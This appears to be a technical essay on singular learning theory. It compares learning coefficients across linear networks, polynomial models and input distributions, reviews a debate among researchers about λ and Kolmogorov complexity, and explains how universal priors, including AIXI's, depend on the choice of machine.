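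Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, derived λ and m for this model for any number of inputs, outputs and hidden units and any true rank. When the network has N inputs and N outputs, their result takes a short form. Let s = H + r, where r is the rank of the true map. If s is less than 2N, then

λ = s(4N − s)/8, plus 1/8 if s is odd

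If s ≥ 2N, then λ = N²/2. The formula assumes that the network is wide enough to represent the true map (H ≥ r), that the inputs vary in all N directions, and that the prior is positive at the solutions.

With three inputs, three outputs and a true map of rank 1, λ is 5/2 at width 1, 7/2 at width 2, 4 at width 3, and 9/2 at width 4 or more. Counting the independent equations a solution has to satisfy gives the same values.

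- At width 1, A and B have six entries between them. Doubling A and halving B leaves the map unchanged, so five directions change it. This gives λ = 5/2.
- A second hidden unit has nothing left to do, and its contribution has to vanish on the two input directions and two output directions that the true map does not use. After a change of coordinates, this adds the term (a₁² + a₂²)(b₁² + b₂²) to the loss. Each bracket alone has a coefficient of 1, and the product has λ = 1 and m = 2. The total is 7/2.
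- With two spare units, the spare parts of A and B are 2 × 2 matrices whose product has to be zero. The solutions that take up the most volume have a spare part of A with rank 1, which is one equation, and a spare part of B that sends the remaining direction to zero, which is two more. Three equations add 3/2, and the total is 4.
- With three or more spare units, the smallest number of equations is four, which adds 2. The total is 9/2.

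The last value is the coefficient of an ordinary linear regression in which each of the nine matrix entries is a separate parameter. Beyond width 4, extra hidden units no longer raise λ, although each adds six parameters.

The formula gives the following values for every possible rank.

| Width | Parameters | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3/2 | 5/2 | – | – |
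| 2 | 12 | 5/2 | 7/2 | 4 | – |
| 3 | 18 | 7/2 | 4 | 9/2 | 9/2 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 9/2 | 9/2 | 9/2 |
| 5 or more | 30 or more | 9/2 | 9/2 | 9/2 | 9/2 |

The formula depends on H and r only through their sum, s = H + r, so adding a hidden unit raises λ by the same amount as increasing the true map's rank by one. Knowing that λ = 4 is therefore not enough to identify the map a network has learned, since it could be a map of rank 2 in a network of width 2, a map of rank 1 in a network of width 3, or the zero map in a network of width 4.

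Unlike with the polynomial models, however, switching between these networks never reverses the order of the coefficients. At every width in the table, a map of higher rank has a coefficient at least as high as a map of lower rank. Greater width makes the differences smaller and eventually removes them. At width 3, the coefficient is lower for a map of rank 1 than for one of rank 2, but at width 5 the two are equal, so λ no longer gives a Bayesian learner any reason to expect a low rank.

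Published calculations for other sizes agree with the count. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) considers three inputs, four outputs, three hidden units and a true map of rank 3, and reports a theoretical λ of 6 and a numerical estimate of 6.329. The map has the highest possible rank, so all twelve entries of its matrix have to be right, and the count gives a λ of half of twelve, or 6.

Width also affects how much data a Bayesian learner needs. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) fits networks of width 1 to 6 to 500 examples from one true map of rank 3, with six inputs and six outputs. Widths 1 and 2 are too narrow to represent the map. For widths 3, 4, 5 and 6, the formula gives λ = 13.5, 15, 16 and 17, so the expected excess prediction errors (λ/500) are about 0.027, 0.030, 0.032 and 0.034. The width-6 network therefore needs about 26 per cent more data than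 the width-3 network to reach the same expected error.

This dependence makes it circular to choose the width using λ. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* shows that the correct penalty for each candidate rank depends on the true rank, which is what the statistician is trying to find. One way to avoid this problem is to estimate the free energy from posterior samples, which doesn't require knowing the true map. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) demonstrates this method on a linear network of the same size, again with a true map of rank 3.

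Depth can matter as well as width. A linear network with L layers of one unit each computes w₁w₂⋯w_L · x. If the true function is zero, λ = 1/2 at every depth. Only the multiplicity m changes, and it equals L. Wider layers give more complicated values of λ. Murfet, commenting on Skalse's post, mentions Aoyagi's result that λ for deep linear networks stays below a fixed bound however many layers they have.

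### Activation functions

Most neural networks apply a nonlinear activation function σ at each hidden unit. Changing σ can change λ even for the zero function. Take a network with one input and one hidden unit, f(x) = a · σ(bx), with bounded inputs that are not all zero, and let the true function be zero.

If σ is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped activation function, then σ(bx) is roughly proportional to bx for small b, so K is comparable to a²b², giving λ = 1/2 and m = 2. If the unit squares its input instead, K is proportional to a²b⁴ and λ = 1/4, and if it cubes its input, λ = 1/6. In general, the coefficient here depends on the first non-zero term in the Taylor series of σ, its expansion in powers of the input. With more hidden units, later terms can matter too. According to a remark in the discussion of *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, an activation function with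 a "sparse" Taylor series can also give a low λ.

The post itself, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, questions how much exact values like these matter. It denies that λ in the infinite-data limit controls generalisation and free energy in the cases people care about, but praises the sampling methods that singular learning theory has contributed. Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne who works on the theory, replies that the post's main example has a problem. If the post is right, an architecture's exact λ could be a poor guide to how a trained network behaves, whether or not λ differs between architectures.

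### Can a function have a low λ?

In the discussion of Skalse's post, one commenter asks why a mismatch between λ and Kolmogorov complexity should count against singular learning theory. If neural networks learn functions with a low λ in preference to functions with short programs, the commenter argues, then λ is the better measure. Skalse replies, in part, "It is a type error to describe a function as having low RLCT" (RLCT is another name for the learning coefficient). Skalse means that a function has a learning coefficient only relative to an architecture, so the same function may have a high coefficient in one architecture and a low one in another.

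The examples above support him on this point. The same rank-1 map has four different coefficients at different widths, and x⁴ moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top when the powers swap places. Anyone who says a function has a low λ therefore also has to name the architecture, the prior and the input distribution.

Murfet does not dispute this. In his reply, he says that λ measures how complex it is to represent a given probability distribution "using parameters from the model", not an intrinsic, model-free complexity of the distribution. He contrasts it with Kolmogorov complexity, which he calls "a kind of absolute measure". He adds that a learning machine could make it very hard to refine an almost correct parameter near the zero function and very easy near x², and he sees no paradox in this. The one-parameter model with 1 + θ³ is a small example of such a machine.

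Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objects to a different part of the argument, Skalse's claim that singular learning theory "abstracts away from both the prior and the parameter-function map" and so cannot explain generalisation. Foré answers that the definition of λ includes both, and notes that the counterexample itself relies on an unusual map affecting λ. He also cites the λ/n result for prediction error as a statement about generalisation.

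Foré is right about the definition of λ, but his point doesn't answer Skalse's main complaint. The general theorems hold for any analytic parameter-function map, including both orders of the powers in the polynomial model. We can use them to derive what follows once we know λ for each function. But to find which functions have a low λ, we have to study the particular map, as Aoyagi and Watanabe did for linear networks.

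### Are the polynomial models too artificial?

Jesse Hoogland, who also works on singular learning theory, suspects that Skalse's example is pathological because its symmetries are generic, meaning present at every parameter setting. For instance, doubling θ₂ and halving θ₃ leaves the function unchanged whatever their values. In the original example, such symmetries remove the same ten directions everywhere, so λ is 5/2 for every function.

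Hoogland is more interested in symmetries that exist only at some parameter settings. A ReLU network with one input computes a function made of straight pieces joined at breakpoints. If two neighbouring pieces form a single straight line, the breakpoint between them has no effect on the function and can slide along the line until it reaches the next breakpoint. This gives the parameters a new free direction. Functions with fewer real bends leave more breakpoints free to slide, so Hoogland expects simpler functions to have more of these local symmetries.

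Another commenter makes a similar argument about width. Suppose the data come from a network with three hidden units and the learner has four. The spare unit can have the same input weights as a useful one and produce any share of that unit's output, or it can have zero output weights and any input weights. If the true function needs all four units, the weights have none of this freedom. The linear networks behave in the same way. At width 2, the coefficient is 7/2 for a map of rank 1 and 4 for a map of rank 2. Skalse questions whether the commenter is just assuming that the network's inductive bias matches our expectations about the world. The commenter replies that the only assumption is that smaller networks better match the process that generates real data.

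Hoogland's objection to generic symmetries does not apply to the repaired polynomials, which have no symmetries because each function comes from only one parameter setting. Their learning coefficients differ because a high power is flat at zero. Hoogland also suggests measuring λ relative to the largest value it takes in the model class, but this does not remove the reversal. In both versions the largest value is 5/2, which belongs to polynomials with all five coefficients nonzero, so subtracting it from every entry in the table, or dividing by it, preserves the two opposite rankings.

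He also compares the choice of architecture to the choice of universal machine. He thinks it may add an uninteresting constant, and he conjectures that something like the invariance theorem holds for λ. But adding the same constant to every function's learning coefficient would not explain the reversal, because it would leave the differences between coefficients unchanged. In one version of the polynomial model, the coefficient of the constant function 1 is 4/9 higher than that of x⁴, and in the other it is 4/9 lower.

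The repaired model is as artificial as the original and shows only that a reversal is possible. Skalse calls his own example "artificial and cherry-picked" and says that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. Liam Carroll, who wrote a series of introductory essays on the theory, calls the example pathological. He expects λ and Kolmogorov complexity to correlate reasonably well in practice, and cites a small network whose posterior gives more probability to a solution with one active unit than to one with two.

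Murfet separates two questions that the discussion had conflated. The first is how a model with more parameters than it seems to need can generalise well at all. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, subject to doubts about the infinite-data limit, the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, and the condition of relatively finite variance. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people give them. He says an answer must include something specific to neural networks, and the only relevant results he lists concern tanh networks, shallow ReLU networks and deep linear networks. He calls these results "far from resolving" the question, and Skalse replies that this is exactly his criticism.

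Skalse would therefore study the parameter-function map directly. He says this map is why fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, generalise differently from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image. He gives the same reason for the difference between transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent design. He thinks it fairly likely that such differences have a large effect on whether a model learns goal-directed behaviour in a given training setup.

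## How does the input distribution change the complexity of a learned function?

The excess loss K(w) is an average over inputs, weighted by the input distribution, so changing that distribution changes K even when the architecture, the prior and the true function stay the same. If the truth is realisable, however, the learning coefficient λ depends on which inputs occur and, under a mild condition, not on how often they occur.

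### Support and frequency

Let k(x, w) be the divergence, at a single input x, from the true distribution of outputs to the model's. It is never negative, and

K(w) = ∫ k(x, w) q(x) dx

Suppose two input distributions q₁ and q₂ have the same support and are within constant factors of each other, so that c₁q₁(x) ≤ q₂(x) ≤ c₂q₁(x) for positive constants c₁ and c₂. Multiplying by k(x, w) and integrating over x gives c₁K₁ ≤ K₂ ≤ c₂K₁ for the corresponding losses. Lin proves that losses that bound each other in this way have the same learning coefficient λ and multiplicity m.

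If only finitely many inputs occur, such constants always exist, because they are the smallest and largest ratios between the two sets of frequencies. For a fixed collection of cat and dog photographs, for example, λ is the same whether a learner draws cats 99 per cent of the time or 1 per cent of the time. Murfet and Troiani, whose Turing machines read inputs from a finite set, prove that comparable losses also have zero curvature in the same directions. The amount of curvature in the other directions can differ.

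Removing inputs from the support can lower λ but cannot raise it. Suppose we keep only the inputs in some set A and rescale, so that q₂(x) = q₁(x)/q₁(A) on A and zero elsewhere. Then K₂ ≤ K₁/q₁(A), so λ₂ ≤ λ₁. Each input in the support is a condition that a solution has to meet, so removing inputs removes conditions. The same argument inside a small ball around one solution shows that its local coefficient can't rise either.

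The condition on the densities is necessary. Take a single unit ReLU(w − x), with w between 0 and 1, and let the true function be zero. The unit's output is non-zero only for inputs below w. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, then K = w³/6 and λ = 1/3. If their density is 2x, then K = w⁴/12 and λ = 1/4. The two densities have the same support, but the ratio of the second density to the first goes to zero at x = 0, and a nearly correct unit makes all its errors close to that point.

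Realisability is necessary too. Suppose a model outputs w² for every input, while the true outputs are −1 for one input and 1 for another, so no value of w fits both. Let p be the probability of the input whose true output is 1.

- For p below 1/2, the best setting is w = 0. The loss rises from its minimum like (1 − 2p)w², so λ = 1/2.
- At p = 1/2, the quadratic term disappears. The loss rises like w⁴/2, so λ = 1/4.
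- For p above 1/2, the best settings are w = ±√(2p − 1), and λ is 1/2 again.

Moving from 49 to 50 per cent therefore halves λ, even though the support stays the same. A network trained on natural text or photographs probably cannot match the true distribution exactly, so input frequencies may affect its learning coefficient even in the limit of large data.

### Counting the conditions

An ordinary polynomial regression shows how λ grows with the support. The model is f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂x + θ₃x² + θ₄x³ + θ₅x⁴, with a uniform prior on the five coefficients, and only j distinct inputs occur. K is zero when the model's output is right at all j inputs, and each input gives one linear equation in the coefficients. Up to five such equations are independent, because a polynomial of degree four can take any values at five points. A linear change of coordinates then makes K comparable to a sum of j squares.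 Any further equation follows from the first five, so

λ = min(j, 5)/2

| Distinct inputs | λ | Free directions at a solution | λ log n at n = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 3/2 | 2 | 20.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 27.6 |
| 5 or more | 5/2 | 0 | 34.5 |

These values hold whichever polynomial is the true one. If the only inputs are 0 and 1, x and x⁴ give the same outputs, so they solve the same problem, with λ = 1. Here λ measures the precision needed to get two outputs right, and it is the same for x and x⁴.

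The same point applies to Skalse's machine with 15 parameters, where the earlier value of λ = 5/2 assumed at least five distinct inputs. Skalse's single data point has to be x = 1 with output 1, since all five functions fit it. If this is the only input that ever occurs, then

K = ½ (θ₁ + θ₂θ₃ + θ₄θ₅θ₆ + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅ − 1)²

The expression in brackets has a nonzero derivative with respect to θ₁ everywhere, so its zeros form a smooth surface. The local coefficient is therefore 1/2 with m = 1 at every solution, including those that compute x⁴ and those that compute the constant. On this reading of the example, λ is the same for all five functions, and any preference among them comes from the constant-order terms, which depend on how much prior probability lies near each function.

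In a linear network, λ depends on the number of directions in which the inputs vary, much as it depends on the number of distinct inputs for polynomials. With three inputs, three outputs and at least five hidden units, λ is 9/2 when the inputs vary in all three directions. If the inputs all lie in a plane through the origin, the outputs depend on only six numbers and λ is 3. If they all lie on a line through the origin, λ is 3/2. The rank of the true map can also change, since a map of rank 3 acts as a map of rank 2 on a plane of inputs.

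Murfet and Troiani work out the corresponding geometry for a Turing machine that detects whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. They run it for two steps on six strings, each with probability 1/6, and allow small probabilities of error when a universal machine reads its code. The space of such noisy codes has 30 dimensions. To second order, the curvature matrix entry for code positions i and j is proportional to the average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) over the input strings x, where gᵢ(x) counts the single reading errors at position i that make the output wrong on x.

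The curvature is non-zero in only 4 of the 30 directions. In 24 directions the errors have no effect on the output to second order, and in two more, errors at different positions cancel. If errors at a position change the output only on strings outside the six test strings, then gᵢ is zero on the whole support and that position adds no curvature. The flatness around this program therefore depends on the test strings as well as on the code.

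### Rare inputs

An input that almost never occurs raises λ as much as a common one. Suppose a model outputs a on a common input and b on a rare one, and the true outputs are 1 and 0. Up to constant factors,

K = (a − 1)² + δb²

where δ is the frequency of the rare input relative to the common one. For every positive δ this is a sum of two squares and λ = 1. At δ = 0 the parameter b is free and λ = 1/2. The coefficient jumps from one value to the other however small δ is.

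The volume V(ε) changes more gradually. Let a be uniform between 0 and 2 and b uniform between −1 and 1, with δ = 10⁻⁶.

| ε | V(ε) |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.1 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00079 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0000079 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000000079 |

While ε is well above δ, each hundredfold reduction in ε divides the volume by about ten, as it would with λ = 1/2. Every value of b between −1 and 1 is still acceptable in this range, because b adds at most δ to the loss. Below ε = δ, each hundredfold reduction divides the volume by a hundred, as it would with λ = 1.

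A Bayesian learner with n examples resolves errors down to about 1/n. The model therefore behaves as if λ were 1/2 until n passes about 1/δ, which is a million examples here. By then the learner can expect to have seen the rare input once. Even after that, the formal value of λ overstates the penalty. At n = 10⁸, λ log n is 18.4, but −log V(1/n) is only 11.8. Most of the difference is the constant ½ log(1/δ), which the theorem about λ does not include.

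The rule that frequencies do not matter therefore holds only in the limit of infinite data. If the rare input were as common as the other one, λ would still be 1, but the second parameter would start contributing to the complexity after a few examples instead of a million.

Sampling estimates also miss rare inputs. For this model, a perfect sampler with the settings used earlier (n = 100,000, β = 1/log n and γ = 1) gives about 0.97 when δ = 10⁻³, 0.82 when δ = 10⁻⁴ and 0.51 when δ = 10⁻⁶. The true value is 1 in all three cases.

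### Inputs outside the support

Two solutions can agree on every input the distribution produces but differ on other inputs. If their local learning coefficients differ, a Bayesian learner prefers one of them, even though no example distinguishes them.

A model with two parameters is enough to show this. On training inputs it outputs w₁w₂², and the true output there is 0. On all other inputs it outputs w₁ − w₂. Both parameters are uniform between 0 and 1. Training inputs make up the whole support, so K = ½w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along two edges of the square:

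- Where w₂ = 0, the output on other inputs is w₁, which is positive. Away from the corner, K grows like w₂⁴ and the local coefficient is 1/4.
- Where w₁ = 0, the output on other inputs is −w₂, which is negative. K grows like w₁² and the local coefficient is 1/2.

Both kinds of solution have the same loss, so the odds in favour of w₂ = 0 should grow like n^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million examples. Murfet and Troiani warn that lower-order terms can matter in such comparisons, so the table gives posterior odds calculated from the integrals, using the expected loss in place of the loss on a random sample.

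| n | n^(1/4) | w₁ above 0.9 against w₂ above 0.9 | Positive against negative output elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.5 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 7.9 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 32 | 25 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |

The estimate of roughly 30 to 1 is about right for stretches of the two edges far from the corner, but much too high for the whole edges. The edges meet at w₁ = w₂ = 0, where both parameters are small and nearly every setting fits well. Much of the probability on the negative side lies near this corner, which the local coefficients of the edges do not describe.

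Before any data arrive, all these odds are 1 to 1 by symmetry. Examples that contain no information about the other inputs still shift the odds, because the same two parameters determine the outputs on both kinds of input. If the model had separate parameters for the other inputs, the odds would stay at 1 to 1 for any n.

Adding the other inputs to the support raises the local coefficients, as the monotonicity result implies. If the true output on those inputs is ½, the only solution is w₁ = ½ and w₂ = 0, and its local coefficient rises from 1/4 to 3/4. If the true output on those inputs is −½, the only solution is w₁ = 0 and w₂ = ½, and its local coefficient rises from 1/2 to 1.

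### One set of weights on several datasets

Since λ depends on the data, a researcher can keep a trained network fixed and calculate its coefficient for different datasets. George Wang, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues introduced this idea in 2024 as the "refined local learning coefficient". One refinement replaces the training distribution with another, such as computer code instead of general text. The other lets only some of the weights vary, such as those of a single attention head, a transformer component that moves information between positions in a text. They applied both to a small two-layer transformer to track how its heads specialised during training and which kinds of data each head was used for.

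Suppose a parameter setting w₀ fits two datasets A and B exactly, and we mix them in any fixed proportion. The mixture's support contains both datasets' supports, so by the support result its local coefficient is at least the larger of the two separate coefficients. How much larger it is depends on whether the same weights matter for A and B. If the model outputs the weight a on A and a different weight b on B, each dataset alone has a coefficient of 1/2 and the mixture has a coefficient of 1. If it outputs a on both, all three coefficients are 1/2. Comparing the mixture's coefficient with the separate ones can therefore indicate whether two tasks share parameters.

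This inference is less reliable for a real network. Weights that fit general text well may not be at a minimum of the loss on code alone, which can make the estimate too low or even negative. Two datasets may also differ in how strongly their patterns affect the loss, so estimates made with the same sampler settings may reflect more of the patterns in one dataset than in the other.

### Weak patterns in text

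In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) study which patterns in a text affect estimates of the learning coefficient. They form a matrix of the probabilities q(y|x) that a sequence y of tokens (words or parts of words) follows a sequence x. A singular value decomposition, weighted by how often each x occurs, splits this matrix into a sum of patterns called modes, each with a singular value that measures its strength.

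In the simplest case, a sequence x is always followed by y, and y never follows anything else. That pair is a mode by itself, with a singular value equal to the square root of the probability of x. A pair with probability one in a million has a singular value of 0.001. Chen and Murfet also computed modes from the Pile, a large public collection of text. One strong mode links "in response", "in order", "were subjected" and many other two-token sequences to the next token "to". Others involve closing brackets, or newlines after punctuation.

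Discarding the modes below some cutoff leaves a coarser distribution, which may not be a proper probability distribution. The effective true distribution is the proper distribution closest to the truth, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, among those that the remaining modes can express. The main theorem bounds the difference between the learning coefficient a sampler estimates on the real text and the one it would estimate on the effective true distribution.

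The theorem assumes that, throughout the region the sampler explores, replacing the real distribution with the effective one changes the gradient of the loss by less than A and the loss itself by less than B. The proof runs two samplers from the same starting point with the same random noise, one on each distribution. At every step the difference in gradients pushes them apart by an amount proportional to A, while the pull toward the trained weights brings them together again. The samplers therefore stay close, and so do the average losses they record. For equal step sizes and large samples, leaving out terms that can be made arbitrarily small, the estimates differ with high probability by less than

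nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB

Q limits how fast the loss can change as the weights move, and M limits how fast the loss's gradient can change. The bound requires nβM < γ, so the pull, with strength γ, has to be stronger than the curvature of the loss scaled by nβ.

Chen and Murfet check this requirement against their settings for Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. With nβ = 10 and γ = 300, M must be below 30. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers. The closest figure they cite is a largest eigenvalue of about 150 for a small image classifier, which is five times the limit. They take reported gradient norms from the training of large language models to suggest that Q is below 10. With Q = 10 and an assumed M = 20, the bound is 10A + 20B. They argue that A and B should be small for patterns a network cannot learn, but they do not measure either.

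A calculation for a quadratic loss points to another limitation. In a direction with curvature h, a perfect sampler's estimate gains

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

where the true contribution is 1/2. The theorem's requirement makes nβh smaller than γ in every direction, so each direction adds less than 1/4. Where the theorem applies to such a loss, the pull toward the trained weights has already removed more than half of the true coefficient. The theorem shows that the estimate is insensitive to weak patterns in this regime, but the regime is one in which strong directions also count for too little.

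Their qualitative conclusion matches the model with the rare input. Raising the inverse temperature β makes the sampler more sensitive to small differences in loss, so rarer pairs of tokens begin to affect the estimate, while lowering it leaves only coarse patterns. Two estimates made from the same text at different values of β may therefore be measurements against different effective distributions.

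Chen and Murfet suggest a possible reason why estimates of the learning coefficient are so stable for language models, though they do not claim to have settled the question. The weights of a large trained network are probably not at a minimum of the loss on the full distribution of text, but they may be close to a minimum of the loss on the patterns the network has already learned. The sampler may in effect be exploring this second loss.

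### The worst case over all inputs

The ordinary theory assumes that all examples come independently from one distribution, so little of it applies to a classifier trained on photographs of animals outdoors and then used on photographs of animals indoors. In *From SLT to AIT*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, Bushnaq (2025) derives a bound that needs no assumption about where the inputs come from. The bound applies to a Bayesian learner that predicts binary labels one at a time and updates on each label once it is known.

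The derivation compares the learner with a fixed parameter setting w* that predicts well.

1. The learner's total logarithmic loss on n labels is minus the logarithm of the probability that the settings give those labels, averaged over the prior.
2. Choose a tolerance ε and keep only the settings whose log-probabilities are within ε of those at w* for every possible input and label. Dropping all other settings can only lower the average.
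3. Each remaining setting gives the n labels a log-probability at most nε below that of w*. If these settings hold a share V of the prior, the learner's total loss exceeds that of w* by at most nε + log(1/V).

None of these steps depends on how often an input occurs. The volume behind λ does depend on this frequency, because it includes every setting whose average error over the training distribution is small. Bushnaq's volume V includes only settings that also agree with w* on the worst input.

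The model with one common and one rare input gives an example of this bound. Let a and b now be the log-odds of the label on the two inputs, with the same priors as before and true values a = 1 and b = 0. If both parameters are within ε of these values, every log-probability is within ε of the truth, so V is at least ε². For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, log(1/V) is at most 19.9 bits and nε adds 1.4 bits. Over a thousand examples, the learner therefore loses at most about 21 bits more than someone who knows the true probabilities. This holds even if the rare input never occurs in the first 500 examples and makes up all of the last 500. The bound does not depend on the frequency δ, which determined when b began to matter in the ordinary theory.

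The exponent in ε² is 2, twice the value of λ, because the two use different units. Close to a solution, the excess loss is proportional to the square of the difference in log-probability. The doubling also makes the bound looser than the ordinary formula when the inputs do come from one distribution.

This bound also differs between the tied solutions w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 0. If the outputs w₁w₂² and w₁ − w₂ are log-odds and ε = 0.001, specifying the reference solution w₁ = ½, w₂ = 0 on both kinds of input takes at most about 13.4 bits. With w₁ = 0, w₂ = ½ as the reference, it takes at most about 16.9 bits. The volumes shrink like ε^(3/2) and ε², respectively. These exponents are twice the coefficients, 3/4 and 1, that the solutions had when all inputs were in the support.

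The bound limits the learner's total loss as long as the learner keeps receiving labels. It does not guarantee a good prediction on the first indoor photograph, because a few early mistakes after the change could account for all of the roughly 20 bits of loss that the bound allows. It also does not cover a network that stops learning before deployment, which could repeat the same mistake on every new input.

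The comparison doesn't always need to cover every possible input. Bushnaq notes that if an image classifier will never receive pictures above a certain brightness, we can leave those pictures out. This can enlarge V and tighten the bound. Someone still has to decide which inputs to allow, but they can include inputs that are missing from the training data.

Bushnaq leaves open whether V follows a power law in real networks for small ε, as the ordinary volume does, and whether existing samplers could estimate its exponent. He expects that exponent to be larger than the ordinary learning coefficient, because a solution that works on all inputs also works on the training inputs. But how much larger it is in practice is unknown.

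## How does Kolmogorov complexity depend on the universal machine?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the universal machine, but the invariance theorem limits how much. Unlike λ, Kolmogorov complexity is defined without a data distribution, so changing the inputs cannot affect it.

### The theorem and its proof

Let K_U(s) be the Kolmogorov complexity of the string s on machine U, in bits. U is universal if it can simulate every other machine. That is, each machine V has an interpreter, a fixed string v, such that for every program p, U produces the same output from v followed by p as V does from p alone.

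The invariance theorem states that for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that K_U(s) and K_V(s) differ by at most c for every string s. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives the standard proof:

1. Let p be a shortest program for s on V, so that its length is K_V(s).
2. Put the interpreter v in front of p. Given this longer program, U imitates V running p and outputs s.
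3. Therefore K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + |v|, where |v| is the length of the interpreter.
4. V is also universal, so it has an interpreter u for U, and K_V(s) ≤ K_U(s) + |u|.

The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter and does not depend on s. If both interpreters are 10,000 bits long, the complexities on the two machines differ by at most 0.001 per cent for a string whose complexity is a billion bits. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that, for two fixed machines, the complexity per symbol converges to the same value as a sequence gets longer.

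The two inequalities also imply that if s is more complex than t on U by more than |u| + |v| bits, it is more complex on V too. They don't guarantee this for smaller gaps. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) gives one Python program that prints zeros forever and another that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. They are about 20 and 65 characters long, a gap of roughly 350 bits at eight bits per character. A standard Python interpreter is millions of bits long, so the theorem doesn't rule out another machine ranking the two sequences in the opposite order.

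### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff, one of the three independent founders of the theory, used program length to define a prior for predicting sequences of bits. His prior M_U(x) is the probability that a universal machine U produces output beginning with x when its input bits are random, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A given program of L bits has probability 2^(−L), so sequences with short programs get more probability.

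Changing the machine changes this prior by at most a constant factor:

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−|v|) · M_V(x) for every x

This holds because the first |v| random bits are the interpreter v with probability 2^(−|v|), and after reading v, U behaves exactly like V. The same argument with u gives the reverse inequality, so each universal prior is at least a fixed fraction of every other.

For prediction, the factor bounds the extra loss from using one machine instead of another. A learner that predicts each bit from the previous ones using M_U has a total logarithmic loss of −log₂ M_U(x) on x. This is at most |v| bits more than the loss of a learner using M_V, however long the sequence is. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) cite a related result that if a program generates the sequence without randomness, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple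 of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the machine therefore changes this bound only by a constant.

### A machine with one string built in

The constant can be as large as we like. Müller takes an ordinary universal machine N and a string s of a million coin flips, which almost certainly has no program on N much shorter than itself. He then defines a second machine, B, which prints s if the program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, B drops the 1 and runs the rest as N would.

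| String | Complexity on N | Complexity on B |
|---|---|---|
| s | about 1,000,000 | 1 |
| any other string t | K_N(t) | K_N(t) + 1 |

B is universal, because the single bit 1 is an interpreter for N. An interpreter for B on N has to contain s, so it is about a million bits long. The invariance theorem holds for this pair with a constant of about a million. When fed random bits, B prints s with probability greater than 1/2, while N prints it with probability about 2^(−1,000,000). The theory has no criterion for preferring N to any other universal machine, as Müller points out, even though B looks contrived.

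The same trick can put any finite list of strings in any order. Take the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ from the polynomial example, written out as strings, and suppose that N ranks them from simplest to most complex in that order. The following machine reverses the ranking:

| Program | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | x⁴ |
| 10 | x³ |
| 110 | x² |
| 1110 | x |
| 11110 | 1 |
| 11111 followed by p | whatever N outputs for p |

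The complexities of the five functions now range from one bit for x⁴ to five bits for the constant. Programs that go through N are at least six bits long, so they cannot lower these complexities. Every other string is exactly five bits more complex than it was on N. In general, reordering k strings this way adds k bits to the complexity of every other string.

An infinite list is different. A string of n zeros needs roughly log n bits, and a typical string of n coin flips needs about n. This gap grows without limit, so it eventually exceeds |u| + |v| for any given pair of machines, and a new machine can reverse the order for only finitely many n. (Whether anything similar limits the reversals of λ is a separate question.)

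### Does more data remove the dependence?

Defenders of Solomonoff's prior reply that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. An example is a machine G that Neth would call "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue". On the input 0, G prints ten zeros and then ones forever. On an input starting with 1, it drops the 1 and behaves like N on the rest. Suppose that N's prior gives ten zeros a probability of 0.05, made up of 0.049 for ten zeros followed by another zero and 0.001 for ten zeros followed by a one.

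After ten zeros, N predicts a one with probability 0.001/0.05, or 2 per cent. G has a prior of 0.525 for ten zeros and 0.5005 for ten zeros followed by a one, so it predicts a one with probability 95 per cent. An eleventh zero rules out the built-in program, and from then on G makes the same predictions as N. Over the eleven zeros, N's total loss is 4.35 bits and G's is 5.35. The one-bit difference is the length of G's interpreter for N.

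More generally, if a computable random process generates the data, then with probability one the predictions from every universal machine converge to the true probabilities, and so to each other. But the amount of data this takes depends on the machine. Another machine could have a million zeros followed by ones built in, and it would make its mistake a million bits later. No number of observed zeros is enough for all machines. Sterkenburg similarly points out that if we fix the sequence first and then choose two machines, its complexities on them can differ by any amount. He adds that for every pair of machines there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

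No program can compute the prior, so it is usually approximated, for example by limiting how long each program may run. Neth argues that this conflicts with the appeal to convergence, since computable approximations to different universal priors do not always converge to each other. An actual learner would have to use an approximation, so more data may not remove the effect of the machine.

### Agents that act

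Even a learner with the exact prior can fail to recover from a bad choice of machine when its actions determine which data it sees. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI has a universal prior over all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward, where rewards lie between 0 and 1.

They construct what they call a dogmatic prior from any computable policy (a rule that selects an action after each history) and a small number ε. They add an environment that behaves as the original prior predicts as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. This environment gets 1/ε times as much weight as the original prior.

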